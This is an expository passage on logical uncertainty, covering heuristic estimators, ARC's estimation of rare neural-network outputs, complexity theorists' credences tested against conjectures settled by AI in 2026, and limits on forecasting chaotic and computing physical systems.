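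The same weakness appears in physical predictions. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 frictionless balls starting at random places on the left half of a pool table, each moving at one metre a second in a random direction. Describing the state of the table takes 60 numbers. Treating the balls as independent reduces the problem to the position and velocity of a typical ball, which takes four numbers, and within 20 seconds that ball is almost equally likely to be on either side. But if all the balls move almost straight up and down the table, without ever crossing the middle or colliding, they stay on the left. The chance of this falls only as 1/t¹⁵ with time t, while the bias toward the left in the simple estimate falls exponentially. Eventually, nearly all of the true bias comes from this case, which the estimate leaves out. The estimate is still good enough to show that the chance of a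 ball being on the left is near one half, but it badly understates how far from one half that chance is.

### Heuristic estimators

Computers can check proofs, and Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for arguments that fall short of proof. Their heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). It does not look for arguments itself. They ask for six properties:

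- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice that of X plus three times that of Y.
- Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

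Two of these, about irrelevance and independence, have no exact statement yet, and in 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. Simple candidates fail. One takes the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else provable about them. The best provable bounds on each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the four quantities is 1 and the rest are 0.

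Another candidate estimates how often a logical circuit outputs 1 by treating the inputs of every gate as independent. In a small example with three input bits, it gives 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. Tracking selected correlations can improve the method, but the version Christiano and colleagues tried often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. It is better at using arguments about correlation but worse at staying consistent with proofs.

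Even an ideal estimator's estimates would sometimes get worse as it read more arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate the wrong way. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, much as someone can mislead a reasoner by choosing which true theorems to show it.

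An estimator's advantage over a betting market is that it could respond to an argument as soon as it reads it. A logical inductor would not change its price when shown the argument about twin primes. It would rely on such arguments only after they had predicted well many times, which is roughly how people came to trust them. To build an estimator, however, someone would have to work out in advance what makes an argument good.

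### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further requirement that would narrow the search. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose it is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any digits, it expects each to average 4.5, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate reaches the true total, 78. The estimator should not have expected its estimate to fall at any stage, because if it had, it should already have lowered it.

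Formally, the requirement is that G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π. The estimator's estimate of what it would estimate for Y after reading more arguments must equal its current estimate of Y. Unfortunately, a program could satisfy this by recognising questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current one, without being any better at estimating anything else.

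Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that outsiders can check. They fix a collection of problems and require the errors to average 0 over it and to be uncorrelated with certain simpler estimates. The question then becomes how to combine arguments. In one of their cases, the answer is a sum of a vast number of terms, and each argument gives the sum of some of them. Suppose two arguments cover 100 terms each. If they share no terms, the best combination adds the two partial sums. If they share 50, it gives each sum a weight of 2/3, and if they cover the same 100, a weight of 1/2. The right weights therefore depend on the size of the overlap. Christiano and colleagues prove that computing the overlap can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. Their proof covers only weighted sums, but they conjecture that no other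 efficient method of combining the arguments would work either.

A second case, estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers, produced a direct conflict. The permanent is a sum of products, each taking one entry from every row and column, so it must be positive if all the entries are positive. Christiano and colleagues found a combination of three simple estimates that is accurate on average, but it sometimes gives a negative permanent for a table of positive numbers. A more natural combination avoids this but is not accurate on average. They concluded that this way of making the principle precise was unlikely to succeed.

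### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had already built a theory based on average accuracy. They leave out the arguments and look only for the best guess that an efficient program can make. They define a problem as a function f together with a probability distribution over its inputs for each input size. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if no other polynomial-time program improves on its average squared error by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as the inputs grow.

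For example, let f be 1 if a large random number has an even number of prime factors and 0 otherwise. If no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing, always answering 1/2 is optimal.

The errors of an optimal estimator can't be noticeably correlated with anything that an efficient program can compute. If they were correlated with some such quantity Q, adding a small multiple of Q to the estimator would reduce its average squared error, so the estimator would not have been optimal. Two optimal estimators for the same problem must therefore nearly agree on average, because their difference is efficiently computable and neither can have errors noticeably correlated with it. Kosoy and Appel show that many rules of ordinary probability have counterparts for these estimators.

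This gives a standard that a betting market doesn't, namely the best accuracy possible within a stated class of programs. But it applies only to a whole distribution of problems. An isolated conjecture has no optimal estimate until someone decides which problems to group it with, so they still have to choose a reference class. An optimal estimator may also be hard to find. Some of the existence results let the program use a short string of advice for each input size, and a proof that good advice exists may not show how to find it.

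### Estimating neural networks without running them

Christiano, Neyman and Xu did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. ARC wants heuristic estimators for questions about neural networks, especially how often a network would do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count, which is impractical for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Counting catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

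The post proposes a standard for success, the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, is at least as accurate as averaging random runs for the same amount of time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the structure and does not treat a few runs as representative of the rest. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and then a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs are tried and all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, until it received an explanation of why the output is so often 1.

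Taken alone, that answer seems worse than the one from sampling. ARC is betting that an explanation always exists. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs and a rough argument suggests 50%, about 10,000 runs would reveal the gap. The explanation may be that some gates share inputs. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason in that case, but an estimator that knows which ten bits matter can check the combinations.

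In May 2026 ARC reported a more efficient method than sampling for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The average is over random inputs, for one particular set of weights.

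A single unit shows why this can be possible. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and it replaces negative numbers with 0, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from averaging 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006. A whole network has no such exact formula, so Wu and colleagues approximately describe the numbers in each layer in turn, using cumulants: the averages, then the variances and covariances, then measures of how three or more numbers vary together. For a perfect bell curve, all cumulants beyond the covariances are 0. Wu and colleagues track cumulants up to some order and presume that the higher ones don't matter, which is a refined form of the presumption of independence.

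For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is at most about 1/n. Ignoring constant factors, with a width of 1,000 and an error of 0.001, their method takes 10⁹ steps and sampling takes 10¹². The proof assumes that each layer applies a polynomial function. In experiments with the more common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

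The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purpose. N random runs give almost no information about the probability of an event much rarer than 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, with a similar amount of arithmetic, sometimes came within 30% of the right probability for events a hundred times rarer than 1/N. Logical induction has no comparable result, since its guarantees hold only in the limit.

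The method often takes more wall-clock time than sampling because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also acknowledges that the methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve on them by any means, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the main target from 18 June would be networks of width 256 and depth 32, four times as deep as in the warm-up. Phase 1 had closed by 18 August, when a participant, jamesrahenry, surveyed the entries in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026).

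Training is a bigger obstacle than depth. In a random network the higher cumulants are small, so ignoring them does little harm. Training can make particular cumulants important, and an estimator that ignores them then fails for the same reason as the count of solutions for n = 3. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to track, updated at each step of training, but has not yet shown that this works. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier attempts on one- to four-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. Methods that modelled the network's internal activity did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects the estimate for this bias.

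## How well credences in unproved statements have held up

When someone proves or refutes a conjecture, we can check the credences people had in it beforehand. Many such checks became possible on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, by the count in Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). The best records of earlier opinion come from complexity theory, the study of how many steps computations need. Researchers in that field have run polls, and one has published his own probabilities.

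### What complexity theorists believed

The field's central question is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, give the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. If P = NP, a fast way exists. The question was still open in December 2026.

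William Gasarch has polled researchers on it three times, most recently for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019).

| Poll published | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other answers | P ≠ NP, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

Most of the rise from 61% to 88% in the share of respondents choosing P ≠ NP comes from the disappearance of other answers, though *Guess Which Way?* (2024) takes it as a sign of growing confidence. In 2002, 22 people answered that they didn't know. In 2019 Gasarch used an online form, which he suspects made people feel obliged to pick a side. Among people who picked a side, the share choosing P ≠ NP hardly changed between the two polls. These shares also don't measure credence, since the 109 people who chose P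 ≠ NP in 2019 could have been nearly certain or only leaning that way. Among respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest.

The 2019 poll also shows how often respondents contradicted themselves. P = NP would settle several of the other questions, including whether every problem in a larger family called the polynomial hierarchy is also easy. For five of these questions, Gasarch's figures include the answers of respondents who believed that P = NP. Five of their 47 answers were incompatible with that belief. Gasarch thought the respondents who gave them were confused. The sample is tiny, but the respondents chose to answer a specialist poll, and the implications are standard.

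In 2018 Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published numerical estimates that included a 20% chance that P = NP. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, considered this nearly 20 points too high. Williams later discussed the list in Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*. He had originally put P ≠ NP at about 75%, and raised it to 80% after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected. He gave only 45% to EXP ≠ NEXP, the same question with exponential time in place of polynomial time. He gave 80% to NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean that "no" answers in the exponential setting have checkable proofs, as "yes" answers do.

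Many of Williams's colleagues find these numbers odd, but they are consistent with one another. P = NP implies EXP = NEXP, which implies NEXP = coNEXP, so each statement must be at least as probable as the one before it. Williams gives them probabilities of 20%, 55% and 80%.

Williams defends his doubts about P ≠ NP by saying that new algorithms keep surprising people, while proofs that no fast algorithm exists usually confirm what everyone expected. Fortnow replied in 2018 that arguing from past surprises means picking out a few results and ignoring the many theorems that turned out as expected. He compared this to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other people have won. He added that complexity theory had not had a surprise on the largest scale since the early 1990s.

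### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three variables has the stated value". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Each condition rules out one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a program can try only the other seven and then repeat this on what remains, which takes about 7^(n/3), or 1.91ⁿ, steps. Better methods reduce the base further. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured a limit to these savings. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

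In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)), up to a constant in the exponent. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also with a computer-checked proof.

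The 2019 poll did not ask about ETH, although one respondent, Paul Beame, suggested that a future poll should. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch wrote down his own opinion, which he published afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had believed ETH and two similar claims: that no algorithm can find three numbers that add up to 0 in a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps (the 3SUM problem), and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps (APSP). Anthropic found algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Gasarch scores himself "1-for-4" because he also counts the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved and which says that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately.

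Williams did better on a related claim. The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, says roughly that when the conditions can be longer, no algorithm does much better than 2ⁿ. SETH implies ETH, so it was refuted too, and Williams had long said that he didn't believe it. But he told Peterman that it hardly mattered to him whether SETH was true, because assuming it was false gave him good ideas. Impagliazzo had stressed to Williams that he and his colleagues deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture. Both men were partly choosing a useful working assumption rather than stating a credence.

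A single refutation is weak evidence that a forecaster is overconfident, unless the forecaster's credence was very high. Suppose a theorist had a credence of 0.8 in ETH and it was refuted. A well-calibrated theorist is wrong about one in five such claims, while an overconfident one might be wrong about half. The refutation would then be 2.5 times as likely if the theorist were overconfident, which would move someone from even odds to about 71% that the theorist is overconfident. It would be much stronger evidence against a theorist with a credence of 0.999, because a well-calibrated person is wrong about such a claim only once in a thousand.

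Gasarch's four claims are a weaker test than four independent claims would be. If he had given each a credence of 0.9 and they had been independent, the chance that at least three would fail would have been about 1 in 270. But the three that failed all denied that a faster algorithm existed, and the main evidence for each was that many people had looked for one without success. A much stronger searcher undermines that evidence for all three at once. Gasarch had already noticed that his case for P ≠ NP was better. A fast algorithm for satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, which seems implausible in itself, and he regretted having no comparable argument for the other claims.

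### Results that lost their support together

Researchers cared about ETH and SETH largely because so much followed from them. If ETH were true, finding a group of k mutual friends among n people would take about n^k steps, apart from constant factors in the exponent, so no method could do much better than trying every group. If SETH were true, the standard algorithms for comparing two strings of text would likewise be close to the best possible. In 2019 Beame said the field had "a lot riding on SETH" and that SETH could plausibly be false even if P ≠ NP.

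If twenty results rest on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and someone has a credence of 0.9 in it, the chance that all twenty lose their support is 1 in 10, because they all depend on one claim. Treating the results as separate risks, each with a 0.1 chance of losing its support, would put that chance at 1 in 10²⁰. The expected number of results that lose their support is two either way, so someone who checks only the average will not notice the mistake.

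Results that follow from ETH may still be true if ETH is refuted. Suppose the credence in ETH is 0.9, and a result R that follows from it would still have a probability of 0.5 if ETH were false. The credence in R starts at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and falls to 0.5 after the refutation. Fortnow makes the same point about the actual results that relied on ETH. He adds that the new algorithm doesn't help with other well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

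The 3SUM and APSP results had a more direct effect. Each problem is equivalent to 15 to 20 others, so a substantially faster algorithm for one gives a faster algorithm for all. A tally of failed beliefs that listed every equivalent problem would therefore count one surprise up to twenty times.

### When checking cases misleads

Number theorists can often test a conjecture on billions of cases, and the results have misled them several times. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

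Whole numbers with no repeated prime factor can be divided into those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. The Mertens conjecture was that, for every x greater than 1, the counts of the two kinds up to x differ by less than √x. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without producing a specific counterexample, and later calculations found no exception up to 10¹⁶.

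An older case involves li(x), a formula that estimates the number of primes up to x. Up to a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The formula was too high in every case anyone had calculated, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. In 2000 Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found that it is too low for some x near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

People can check only numbers that are small compared with those a conjecture covers, so the checked cases are not a random sample. The presumption of independence does better on two of these examples. If even and odd counts of prime factors came up like coin tosses, the lead would keep switching between them forever, contrary to Pólya's conjecture. The Mertens total would also repeatedly exceed √x, because the running total of a long series of coin tosses sometimes strays unusually far from zero.

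The same reasoning supports the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that the Mertens total grows no faster than x raised to any power above 1/2. Totals of coin tosses obey that weaker limit. By 2004 computers had checked the hypothesis in ten trillion cases, but this alone would not have distinguished it from the failed conjectures. Mathematicians also knew that André Weil had proved a close analogue in the 1940s. Their confidence proved justified in November 2026, when Anthropic released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. A proof of another widely believed statement, VP ≠ VNP, followed within days. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this second result as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It means no formula-like circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent.

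ETH belongs with the misleading cases, because it too was a claim about what happens as n grows without limit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time does nothing cleverer than try every setting on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Experience with real formulas therefore could not have revealed the speedup. The refutation also gives no reason to expect faster solutions to real problems.

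### Which conjectures get settled

OpenAI's October release was a biased sample of open problems. Fortnow reports that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and those probably had the most accessible answers. *What if they are all wrong?* (Pak, 2020) compares some conjectures to a 100-metre dash and others to an ironman triathlon. Conjectures that take less work to settle tend to be settled sooner, so they enter a record of settled conjectures first.

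The bias also depends on whether a conjecture is easier to prove or to refute. Fortnow pointed out in 2018 that one algorithm is enough to show a problem is easy, but showing it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. Imagine 100 claims that various problems are hard, of which 90 are true. If researchers refute three of the ten false claims and can't yet prove any of the true ones, every settled claim will have turned out false, even though a credence of 0.9 in each was exactly right. Gasarch's three failures are partly of this kind.

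A question in the 2019 poll shows this effect. Gasarch asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three experts announcing at 3 a.m. that someone had settled the question, without saying which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 said they would now guess P = NP. Gasarch was surprised by how few switched and said that he would switch too. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in P ≠ NP but thinks a solution by now would be ten times as likely if P = NP. Hearing only that a solution exists should change their odds for P ≠ NP from 19:1 to 19:10, lowering their credence to about 0.66.

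Selection is only part of the explanation, since AI has also proved hard lower bounds. After OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, Gasarch suggested that such successes might remain rare, partly because this one was a counterexample. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), he concedes that the suggestion "did not age well". VP ≠ VNP is a lower bound, and so is a result from the same week on multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. In October OpenAI had found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that either someone would improve on it or a long time without improvement would make him suspect that 2.25 was the best possible exponent. OpenAI proved within weeks that it was, and Gasarch recalls in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove this.

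People have been much worse at predicting when a problem will be settled than which way. Gasarch (2002) records that 79 people in his first poll gave a direct answer about when someone would resolve P versus NP, and 17 of them chose dates before 2020. Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) lists his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he was thinking it would take another 10 to 20 years, and the proof came that autumn. Slow progress also led him to doubt a conjecture that turned out to be true. Researchers had mostly expected that randomness never helps programs with very little memory, but in 2019, after a decade in which a proof had come to seem harder, he wondered whether this was true. OpenAI proved it in the October release.

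## Whether the distant future can be computed

In 1814 the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object. He thought that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. But even a forecaster with all this knowledge might still have logical uncertainty about the distant future. The argument for this has three premises:

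- A physical system can carry out any computation.
- For some such systems, nobody knows a way to find a later state with much less work than going through the steps in between.
- The forecaster is part of the world it forecasts, and smaller than that world.

### A ball that computes

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single ball bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors can carry out any computation. The ball imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The digits of the ball's position serve as the tape, and each round of bounces changes a few digits and shifts the rest left or right. One can arrange the mirrors so that the ball reaches a certain region exactly when a given program halts. No general method can tell which programs halt, so none can tell whether the ball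 will ever reach the region, even when its starting position is known exactly.

In the standard chaotic system that Moore uses for comparison, every step shifts all the digits of the position one place to the left. A forecaster who knows only the first 50 digits can predict about 50 steps ahead, but one who knows the position exactly can find the leading digit after a million steps by looking a million places along. This shortcut fails for Moore's ball because the digits change before they reach the front.

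One of Moore's examples is a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. In 1990, a physicist with perfect knowledge of a ball that imitated this machine could not have said whether the ball would ever reach the region that represents halting. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem later showed that it wouldn't, without any new measurement of the ball. The example shows that a particular case can have a short answer even though no method works for all cases.

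Undecidability matters less for forecasts about a specific time. The undecidable questions are about whether something will ever happen. A forecaster can find the state at a given time by simulating the system up to that time, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

Moore's ball also needs a position with infinitely many digits. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes later results with similar requirements. For example, mathematicians proved in 2021 that no general method can tell whether a certain idealised fluid will ever carry a floating object to a given place. Some researchers consider such results unimportant in practice, because one could in principle understand any finite system by listing all its possible configurations. Other physicists reply that infinite theories are a close and essential approximation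 of the real world, as when climate models treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Even a system of just 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰ configurations, too many to list, so predicting a finite system can still take far too much computation.

### Steps that nobody can skip

Wolfram (1985), in *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems*, argued that the behaviour of many systems is so complicated that it looks random in any practical experiment, even without outside noise. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after t steps takes about as much work as running it for t steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that this definition is loose. It doesn't settle how to compare computers of different designs, or how large a saving counts as a shortcut.

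A more exact result concerns Rule 110, a cellular automaton, which is a row or grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. In Rule 110, every cell holds a 0 or a 1. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours hold a 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are 000001, 000011, 000111, 001101, 011111 and 110001. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains how to encode any Turing machine and its tape in a starting row so that Rule 110 carries out the machine's computation.

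Neary and Woods proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, which means that one can easily translate every problem in P into a question about Rule 110. A fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would then give one for every problem in P. A parallel method counts as fast if its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of t, while the number of processors may grow as a power of t. Problems with such methods form the class NC. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) concludes that no such method for Rule 110 exists unless P = NC, which is "widely believed to be false".

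*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and takes results of this kind to mean that one must simulate every step in sequence. P-completeness doesn't show that, because a parallel method that took √t steps could exist even if P ≠ NC, and it would cut a million steps to a thousand. The belief that P ≠ NC is also a belief about which algorithms exist, like the beliefs that failed in October 2026. And P-completeness concerns only the worst case. The hard starting rows are those that encode a difficult computation, and a typical row might be much easier.

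A fast computer can predict Rule 110 by brute force without much difficulty. A cell's state after t steps depends on at most t cells on either side, so finding it takes about t² updates. For a million steps that is 10¹² updates, which a computer doing a billion a second finishes in about 17 minutes. The lack of a shortcut becomes a serious problem only when the forecaster can't simulate the system much faster than it runs.

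### A forecaster inside the world

Suppose a world has 1,000 cells that each update once a second, and a forecaster's computer can do 100 updates a second. Without a shortcut, forecasting the whole world one day ahead takes ten days. A faster computer would help, but a computer inside the world is made of some of its cells, so it can't do more updates than the whole world does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the world also can't store even one accurate hypothesis about its environment in full detail.

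That rules out a complete forecast of everything, but not forecasts of a small part of the world, because a computer may run much faster than the part it is forecasting.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves limits on forecasting that don't depend on speed or memory. It treats a forecaster as a device that can be set up to consider a question and then answers yes or no. If someone asks the device, "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer is wrong. Every device therefore has something it can't be sure to predict correctly. Adding a second device to handle such questions doesn't help, because the two together form a new device with its own question that it can't answer.

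Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly if they can be set up independently. For example, suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

These theorems hold even in a finite world without chaos, and for devices with unlimited computing power. More thinking therefore can't remove this limit, so it isn't logical uncertainty. The limit is also quite narrow, because a device fails on certain questions, such as those about its own answers, and a different device may be able to answer them. The theorems don't rule out a device that correctly predicts the climate a thousand years from now. They also concern guaranteed yes-or-no answers, but a forecaster can give probabilities instead.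 For example, a logical inductor can assign a probability close to 50% to a sentence about that sentence's own probability.

### The solar system

The planets help separate the two kinds of uncertainty because physicists know the laws of their motion very well. In *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, Laskar and Gastineau (2009) ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years. Every run used the same laws, including general relativity, but started from slightly different positions, all consistent with observations. In most runs the planets continued to move much as they do today, but in about 1% Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated.

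*Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (Mogavero and Laskar, 2021) gives the final count as 21 runs, or 0.84%. Mercury hit the Sun in nine runs, hit Venus in six, and had very close encounters but no collision in five. In the remaining run, Mars passed within 800 kilometres of the Earth and later fell into the Sun.

Tiny differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes because errors in position grow about tenfold every 10 million years. In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) gives the example of a 15-metre error in the Earth's position, which grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, about the distance to the Sun, after 100 million. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports 1,600 simulations with Mercury's starting positions spaced 1.75 millimetres apart, all within 3 metres.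 The paths still diverged completely after about 100 million years, and Mercury's orbit became highly elongated in 0.6% of the runs.

Which of these futures will be ours is an empirical question. The runs differ only in the planets' starting positions, so more calculation can't show which will happen. Better measurements could, but each extra 10 million years of forecast requires another decimal digit of precision. A forecast for 5 billion years would need about 500 more digits, which would mean measuring positions far more finely than the width of an atom.

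The share of possible futures that are unstable is a logical question, because it follows from the laws and the range of starting positions. According to IMCCE's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), estimating it took 7 million hours of processor time, and each run needed nearly four months. Some logical uncertainty remains because only 21 runs were unstable. Another 2,501 runs could easily produce 16 or 26, and narrowing that range would take more runs.

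Laskar had earlier run 1,000 simulations of the solar system without relativity, and Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in more than half of them. This surprised him because he had expected the solar system to be more stable under Newton's laws alone than with relativity included, and five runs by other researchers had suggested the same. Relativity makes Mercury's orbit turn slightly faster, which protects it by keeping its rate of turning from matching that of Jupiter's orbit. Laskar had known both sets of equations but had been wrong about what followed from them.

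Each run of a simulation also introduces errors, because the computer rounds its numbers and moves the planets forward in short time steps. These errors grow just as measurement errors do, so an ordinary simulation would give the wrong future even if it started from the exact positions. Keeping hundreds more digits and taking shorter steps would fix this, which would need much more computing but no new observations.

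Such errors could also have made the planets look unstable when they aren't. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) reports losing Mercury in two experiments, with position shifts of 15 metres in one and 150 metres in the other, and treats this as evidence that the instability is physical.

### Asking for less detail

The things people want to forecast may still be easy to forecast. The temperature of a room, for example, is easy to predict, even though each cubic metre of its air contains more than 10²⁵ molecules and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

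A coarse description works well for the planets too. Laskar's faster method replaces each planet with a ring of matter spread around its orbit and follows the slow changes in the rings in steps of about 500 years, whereas conventional methods need half-day steps to follow Mercury. The method is about 1,000 times faster, and it gave an estimate of about 1% for Mercury before the full simulations did. Mogavero and Laskar's simpler version gives similar statistics and was fast enough for a thousand runs of 100 billion years each. The method becomes inaccurate when planets come close to colliding, so the full equations were still necessary to confirm the collisions.

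Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse descriptions of the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each of these is a single row of 0s and 1s in which a cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. They divided the row into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a rule that predicted the blocks' later values from the earlier ones alone, exactly and for every starting row. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they report finding such a rule for 240 of the automata. They don't know whether the other 16 have no such description or their search was too small.

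In Rule 146, for example, the cells look random. But if we group them into blocks of three, and give a block the value 1 only if all three of its cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule. A block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. Each coarse step covers three ordinary steps and removes one block from each end of every stretch of 1s. We can therefore tell immediately that a stretch of 101 blocks will disappear after 51 coarse steps, or 153 ordinary ones.

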